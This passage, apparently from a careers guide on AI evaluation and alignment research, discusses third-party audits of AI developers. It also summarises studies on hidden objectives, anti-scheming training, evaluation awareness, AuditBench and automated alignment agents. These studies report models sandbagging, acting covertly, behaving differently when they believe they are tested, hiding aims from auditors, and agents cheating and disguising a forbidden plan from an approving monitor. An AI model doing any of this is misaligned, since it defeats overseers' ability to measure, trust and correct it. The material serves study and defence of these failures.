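Near the start of its review, METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published this assurance checklist but could not publish the answers. It had used a similar one when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. A checklist commits the company in writing before anyone knows which assumption will matter most. Lawyers and people who write software specifications will find this work familiar.

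### Requesting documents

A reviewer has to read widely. For example, the internal documents that Anthropic gave METR included the full text of the risk report, a draft critique of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and sample data from the alignment assessments behind a published system card. Anthropic also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's internal autonomy thresholds.

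Documents that existed before the audit are often the best evidence, because nobody wrote them with the auditor in mind. Written answers can be more precise, but the company writes them knowing the auditor will read them. METR used both, and its questions to Anthropic included how the company had calculated the growth in computing power between models and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later report, lists as evidence five passages that the public could not see, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

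Good record keeping starts with a log of every request, its date, the reply and the version of each document. The log is dull to keep, but it helps the auditor see what is missing. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers flagged gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. In the hypothetical case, the auditor could compare the number of servers in the logs with the number on the company's cloud bill.

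### Interviewing staff

Employees know things that nobody wrote down, such as which rule people ignore when a deadline is close. In an NPR article republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Interviewing takes tact, because an engineer may hear a question about a safeguard as an accusation and may worry about what a manager will think of the answer. Questions about particular events usually work better than questions about policy. Nearly everyone says yes to "Do you follow the network policy?", so an auditor will learn more from "Tell me about the last time someone needed internet access for a test." The auditor should ask two people the same question separately, write up her notes the same day, and distinguish what each person saw from what they heard from others.

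Before an interview, an auditor has to tell people whether she can keep their names out of the report and who will see her notes. People speak more freely without a manager in the room. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Testing claims against evidence

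The auditor next compares each statement with the records, and has to decide how many to check. If she examines n records at random and finds no violation, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. With 60 clean server logs, that limit is 4.9%. She would need about 300 clean logs to get it below 1%.

Random sampling is poor at finding rare events. If 5 of 2,000 logs record a forbidden connection, a random sample of 60 has only about a 14% chance of including at least one. To check a claim that no such connection was ever made, an auditor would do better to search every log for outbound connections and look hardest at the teams with the most reason to want one.

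Much of a risk report is argument, which auditors can't test by sampling. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little from sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, because the company would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might accept those consequences to avoid detection, or to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely any evidence about the model's reliability on complex tasks.

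Scepticism also has to be proportionate. METR thought Opus 4 could plausibly do hour-long software tasks reliably with very expensive scaffolding, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, but that this would not be strong evidence of a sabotage risk. METR graded its disagreements with the report as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical one was likely to affect the report's main conclusion. It had no critical disagreements and agreed that the risk was low.

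An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report during the process, so the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Much of a reviewer's effect on a company may therefore never appear in print. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. The auditor needs to record each comment from the company and what she changed in response, since the company may ask her to fix a date and soften a finding in the same email.

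### Negotiating redactions

Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of its report and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts along four criteria:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
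- whether any missing text was material to METR's disagreements with the report

The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

METR accepted the redactions but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information. The hidden details helped to rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for better algorithms, but it kept the estimate itself confidential. To propose this kind of compromise, an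 auditor must understand which details a competitor could use and which ones her conclusion depends on.

The Hugging Face investigation was a harder case because it examined a serious failure. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood. The two nonprofits also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI ultimately provided. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. That acknowledgement is more useful to readers than a general assurance of independence because it indicates how the report might be biased.

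### Stating conclusions with their limits

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Most directors and officials have never trained a model, so the auditor has to write plainly without dropping the conditions under which a finding holds.

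In the hypothetical case, she might write: "One research team ran the model on 12 servers with internet access between April and August. We searched the logs of all 340 servers that the company listed. The cloud provider's bills confirm that list from May onwards, but for March and April we relied on the company's word." A director can understand this without knowing how a server works, and can ask a sensible question about March and April. The director could not act on a phrase such as "controls were generally effective, with exceptions".

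Conclusions also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when one of them no longer holds. METR's 2025 conclusion applied to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and to other models within the scope Anthropic had defined. Newer models and reports need fresh reviews, and METR (2026) lists five Anthropic risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026.

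### METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI

Late in 2026, METR and Apollo Research each agreed to place six people inside a developer, but on very different terms. METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

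Apollo's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months and concerns subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Models do not resort to it even when testers and red teamers push them hard.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
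4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. To assess the first, Apollo has to find out what the training rewarded. For this, OpenAI will provide relevant code, datasets and records of training runs, with the available reasoning and rewards. If strong tests don't produce subversion, the model may have no tendency towards it, or the testers may have missed the right conditions. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but clean records could never fully prove it. The last claim is about what would happen, so Apollo can't settle it from past incidents alone.

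UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also works under an attestation rule, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team removed a batch of data halfway through a training run, Apollo would have to find the change in the training records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Interviews are therefore mostly a source of leads, and assessors need to be good at following them up in the data.

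| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved employees, with OpenAI's involvement if others approach |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
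| Publication | No veto over findings, and METR can publicly question redactions | Two reports, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR's terms are better for finding problems that nobody anticipated. They also come closer to AAL-2, because METR has broad access and depends less on what Anthropic chooses to present. Six people still can't read everything they are allowed to open, so METR has to choose its priorities well. Apollo has a narrower job with clearer questions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. But an assessor whose access covers four claims may never learn about a problem outside them.

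Von Arx also criticised OpenAI for giving none of its four assessors access to its internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and called the investigations valuable, but he agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms support his view.

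An evaluator's working conditions can differ greatly between clients. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it has much narrower access than at Anthropic.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the embedded teams, and another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company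 from working at a second at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. However, METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed OpenAI's approval.

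Anthropic has since turned this distinction into three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. A company has some reason to be cautious with newcomers, who may misread internal data. But if a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic refused permission.

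Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports a further condition, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard had already covered independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

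METR's arrangement at Anthropic nearly meets the conditions on publication and access. Accenture's arrangement does not appear to meet the condition on commercial ties, because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Neither the letter nor AEF-1 is legally binding, and the White House accord does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews. For now, evaluators have to secure these conditions in each contract. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

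### The OpenAI dismissals and confidentiality at work

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. A spokesperson said the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

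Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's characterisation. It said close collaboration with independent safety organisations was still a core part of its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It announced four such agreements the following month.

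Both accounts could be true. An employee can send an evaluator something useful and still break a rule about who may share it, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule selectively. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information the three handled, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

The case shows that permission to work with an evaluator may not cover every document or conversation. An employee who works with an evaluator should get written confirmation of what they may share, which system to use, and who can approve exceptions. The evaluator should ask about those limits before accepting anything, because sharing something informally is riskier for the employee than for the evaluator. OpenAI's rule for Apollo makes the permitted channel clear, but it makes it harder for a worried employee to raise something in private. Anthropic's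 open encouragement to talk to METR gives its staff more protection.

Evaluators have to keep what they learn confidential, even from most of their colleagues. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes periodic reviews of who has access, automated requests to confirm new logins, and security tests and audits at least once a year. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. People who do this work have to be comfortable with these precautions and with not being able to show some of their best work to future employers.

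## What evaluation shares with alignment research, and where they differ

Apollo Research combined evaluation and alignment research in one job when it advertised for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* in autumn 2025. The new hire might build tests for deception and sabotage, study why models scheme, or design ways to control a model that does. Only building the tests is evaluation in the strict sense. Career advisers have long grouped the two fields together. An old guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose high-impact careers, counted the work of ARC Evals (now METR) as technical safety research.

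Two experiments from 2025 required both evaluation and alignment skills. In one, researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked other teams to find it. In the other, researchers trained models to stop acting covertly and then had to work out whether the training had succeeded.

### Finding a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They ran an "auditing game", in which one group builds a model with a known problem and other groups investigate it without being told what the problem is.

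The model's hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Reward models have biases that a model can exploit. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing dozens of supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned to seek high scores in general rather than just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

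Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. One useful prompting technique made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to conceal the aim only when playing the assistant.

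Four teams and one model are too few to show how much the access mattered, since the losing team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents about the biases the model exploited, which a real developer's data might not.

Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers had AI agents play it repeatedly instead. The researchers found that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. This makes it more likely that access explained the human result too.

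Alignment research provided the interpretability tools and the model, which had a deliberately implanted fault. Researchers call such a model a model organism, and building a convincing one takes training experience. Evaluation provided the blind set-up, the check on biases left out of training, and the prompts that got past the model's denials. The fourth team had to rely almost entirely on evaluation skills, which were not enough in this case.

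### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Here the principles forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

The researchers measured covert actions before and after the training with 26 evaluations made up of more than 180 environments. They chose situations very different from the training ones so that a model could not pass by remembering examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

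A rate of 0.4% is one covert action in every 250 attempts. That would be a lot for a model that handles millions of tasks, but these tests were designed to elicit covert actions, so the rate in ordinary work would probably be lower.

The bigger problem was that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be taking a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, and more often when that belief was removed. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

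Writing the principles and training the models on them was alignment research, while designing unfamiliar test situations and clearly defining covert action was evaluation. Altering the models' reasoning required both. The same experiment helped evaluators learn whether the 0.4% was real and alignment researchers learn what had caused it.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A hypothetical example shows how much it can distort a result. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of situations that it thinks are real and 1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 40% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of

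0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

Now suppose that training makes the model better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 90% of them, but changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The developer could report that covert actions had dropped by 70%, even though the model would behave exactly as before with real users.

The problem affects both jobs. Apollo Research gives it as one reason outsiders should test more than the finished model. AISI has a Model Transparency team working on it, and its 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* warns that safety claims become unreliable if models can game evaluations, hide their reasoning or behave differently under observation.

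Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but a model may still detect small signs that a test is artificial. They can read the model's chain of thought, but it may leave out what influenced the answer. They can also examine records of real use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI, though these records cover only the situations that arose. Each method catches some of what the others miss. AISI wants its new researcher to build a benchmark that measures how far people can rely on models' reasoning to monitor them, using reasoning traces that several developers have shared with the institute.

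### How interpretability enters audit work

Interpretability might reveal a problem that a model's answers hide. The duties in the AISI advert include using three interpretability tools (sparse autoencoders, probes and activation oracles) to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's internal activity, such as a sign that the model represents its own statement as false. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

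The Model Transparency job also includes ordinary alignment experiments, such as reproducing emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. Sid Black and two colleagues on the team have already worked on this and published their code, data and model checkpoints.

Interpretability tools have a mixed record in audits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of an open-weight model, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. It used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

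With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers, raised this above 50% without examining the tested model's internals. This success rate overstates how precise the agent was, because it could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

Interpretability helped much more in some cases. For one group of models that argued against AI regulation, activation oracles raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%. But the oracles' answers were sometimes too vague to use, and feature lists from sparse autoencoders left the agent to work out which features mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reliably produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. The agent might stop using the tool after a few tries, follow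 a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and not recognise it as the answer.

These results partly conflict with the hidden-objectives game, where interpretability was key. AuditBench covers many more models and behaviours, so it is the better guide to which tools are generally useful. But its auditor was an AI agent, and a human specialist might get more out of the same feature list. Both studies used faults implanted by researchers, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. An auditor would be wise to start with varied prompts and use interpretability when those prompts leave a specific suspicion unresolved.

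OpenAI's placements show how companies were using these skills at the end of 2026. Goodfire will apply its interpretability platform to training runs to find and fix unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience is its own researchers, and reasonably comments that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but its task is to improve a model rather than assess a claim by OpenAI, so its work is closer to alignment research than to auditing.

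Transluce's pilot is closer to an audit, although the access it has described does not include the models' internal activity. Its staff will read raw chains of thought, large numbers of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe). They can also run some of Transluce's own tests and tools on the models. A candidate for this work would benefit more from practice in reading transcripts than from experience with sparse autoencoders. Apollo stated in its 2025 job advert that it was not hiring for interpretability.

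### The two jobs compared

| | Evaluation | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this model do, under which conditions, and how often? | Why does it do that, and what would change it? |
| Deadline | Usually a release date or the end of a placement | Usually set by the project |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the contract when the model or evidence is confidential | Wide with open models, often restricted inside companies |
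| Unreleased models | Agreed case by case for outsiders | Common inside developers, rare elsewhere |
| Success | A finding that others can rely on | A method or explanation that holds up in new situations |

Evaluators usually work to someone else's schedule. Pre-release tests have to finish before the release. Transluce's pilot will end after six weeks even if its staff still have unanswered questions, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027. Alignment researchers can more often keep working until the result is convincing.

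That difference may shrink if outside testing moves into the training stage, because evaluators who follow a model for months while it trains would have a working rhythm more like a researcher's. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, is among the evaluators who favour the move, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Freedom to publish depends more on the employer and the model than on the job title. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Alignment researchers inside companies face limits too. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that companies like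 itself do a significant share of the work on alignment evaluations and publish it late or not at all. Releasing code and models with every paper would be easier for someone who studies open-weight models, as Black and his colleagues did.

Developers still offer their employees the best access to unreleased models, but some evaluators have better access than most outside alignment researchers. In May 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job listing site, listed pre-release access to frontier models as a benefit of the AISI post. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds. OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publicly report which ones OpenAI refused.

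Success also means different things in the two jobs. AISI wants its research to inform policymakers, feed into international standards, and help developers as an independent technical partner. An evaluation that finds nothing dangerous can therefore be a complete success, if the test would have found any danger that existed. An alignment researcher whose new training method has no effect will usually be disappointed, even if the experiment was sound.

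### Which roles overlap

Evaluation and alignment research overlap most when evaluators study an alignment problem, such as scheming, evaluation awareness, hidden aims or the monitoring of AI agents. Someone who tests whether an agent can evade a monitor will learn most of what they need to build a better monitor. METR says it studies models' ability to evade monitoring and develops methods for tracking the risk of losing control of AI. People in these roles run experiments, train or modify models and look for other explanations of their results, so they could plausibly work in either field.

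Tests of dangerous knowledge overlap less with alignment research. A virologist who judges whether a laboratory protocol would work is doing valuable evaluation, but she learns little about why models behave as they do. Infrastructure work falls in between. Software that runs thousands of agents is useful for alignment experiments too, but an engineer who only maintains it may never get to choose a research question.

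Compliance review barely overlaps with alignment research. A compliance reviewer might check that a company filed its risk report on time, that the right executive approved it, and that staff completed their security training. She needs persistence, careful reading and knowledge of the rules, and could do the job well without ever running a model. Few of these skills would help her design a training method. Some alignment research is just as far from evaluation. 80,000 Hours describes theoretical work in which people spend much of their time proving theorems or developing mathematical frameworks.

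Job titles are a poor guide to the difference between evaluation and alignment research. An applicant who hopes to move into alignment research later could ask how much of the week they would spend designing experiments, whether the team ever trains models, and who decides what to investigate after a surprising result.

### The dispute over value

Some people in AI safety doubt that evaluation deserves so much effort. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that much of it follows the reasoning that something must be done, evaluation is something, and therefore it must be done. He judges proposed evaluations by four criteria and often sees proposals that fail all of them. One criterion is whether scientists can measure the thing rigorously, since a laboratory test can't capture, for example, a model's effect on the economy. Another is whether the result would worry anyone who isn't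 already worried, and he thinks tests of whether AI can automate AI research fail this one. He describes these concerns as tentative.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators have an incentive to design dramatic tests, because frightening findings about new abilities attract the press, technology founders and social media. He also objects to organisations selling evaluations while campaigning for governments to require them. He suggests that evaluators become more ordinary for-profit companies, hired and directed by government institutes and civil society groups that have no stake in the industry.

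*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a reassuring result can also do harm, because a newcomer who is told that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe will probably realise later that they had badly underestimated AI. This is the weakest of the criticisms, because it amounts to a case for withholding true information from officials, and evaluators who did that would soon lose the trust that makes their warnings useful.

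Beth Barnes, who founded METR, made an early case for safety evaluations in a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. Barnes reasoned that developers might build a catastrophically dangerous system because they wrongly believed it was safe, or because they knew the risk but felt forced to go ahead, since a competitor would do something dangerous anyway. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the competitive pressure, because companies could agree in advance to take specific precautions once a model reached a specific result.

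Her argument depends on how reliable the tests are, and they have turned out to be too imprecise for such an agreement. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were above or below 100 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, so companies that had agreed to add safeguards at 100 hours could have argued about whether the model had reached it.

Measuring a danger does not remove it, and sometimes evaluators cannot even finish the measurement. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed. AISI had the expertise to check the claim but no power to delay the release.

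Test results sometimes change what companies do. ITPro reported that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Without testing, OpenAI might have discovered this only after customers were using the agent. But the decision was OpenAI's, and a company under more commercial pressure might have released the model anyway. Evaluation does the most good when someone has the power to act on the results and has committed in advance to doing so.

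The defenders' strongest argument is that nobody can judge a fix without measuring it. In the anti-scheming study, the evaluations showed that the training had a large effect and that some of that effect might be illusory. Without them, OpenAI would have had a plausible method but no good way to know whether it worked.

Critics are also right that tests can help developers make models more capable. Evaluators can use a hacking test to warn the public about a model, but the developer can also use it to find which version hacks best. Evaluators can limit this by keeping tasks private and reporting overall results without details that would help someone train against the tests. The risk is much smaller for tests of deception or sabotage, because developers ought to be trying to improve those scores. Someone troubled by this objection could still work on those tests in good conscience.

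How much talent evaluation takes from alignment research depends on what evaluators would otherwise do. Anthropic's Alignment Science team made helping to mature the science of alignment evaluations one of its top priorities, so evaluation does take up some alignment researchers' time. But a penetration tester or virologist who joins AISI probably wouldn't have invented a new training method otherwise. The loss is greatest when a strong alignment researcher spends years on routine pre-release tests, and smallest when the same person builds a test that other researchers can use to find out which methods work.

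### What models now do themselves

Developers and evaluators have started to automate both evaluation and alignment research. Apollo's 2025 job advert included work on automating the whole process of devising, building, running and analysing evaluations.

The auditing agents Anthropic developed in 2025 show which parts of auditing are easiest to automate. One agent builds a test for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

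Open-ended investigation was harder. On its own, Anthropic's investigator agent solved the hidden-objectives game in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early theory. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents also tended to lose track of long investigations in a way that people would not. These figures may slightly overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic used the same game to develop it.

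A person working with an agent can do better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), such a pair audited three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two normal models, and classified all five correctly. But five models is a small sample, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to automate alignment research on ten problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, invented training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could see one another's results and build on them for up to 48 hours.

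Every problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. If a model doesn't improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only one. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's general abilities.

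For all ten problems, the agents' leading method also improved performance on a benchmark they had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in conversations of up to five turns with an automated auditor, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would therefore have cost about $130, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

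Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. The highest of that many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Leading researchers at AI companies might also have done better than the 28 who took part. The paper's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately.

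In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions may differ more in other respects.

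Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that approved their code. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the researchers note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

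The study suggests that automation will make good evaluations more valuable. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others, so the outcome depended on people choosing a varied set of tests. Starting the agents with a human researcher's idea did not help. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what they find. A junior researcher whose main skill is trying known training methods on a known problem is therefore more exposed to automation than one who can tell whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

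Some alignment work has no benchmark to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Automated research on such tasks could contain errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a model that is still misaligned. This could happen even if the agents were honestly trying to help.

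Evaluators ran into a milder version of this problem in 2026. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

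## Which organisations hire, and who pays for the work

Few organisations evaluate frontier models independently, and most are tiny. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026), while the leading developers employ thousands. Kevin Werbach, director of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the network of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

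These organisations are growing quickly, with money from donors, investors, governments and AI companies. Applicants should find out which of these pays for a job, because the source of funding affects how freely staff can criticise a developer and how long the job is likely to last.

### Nonprofits

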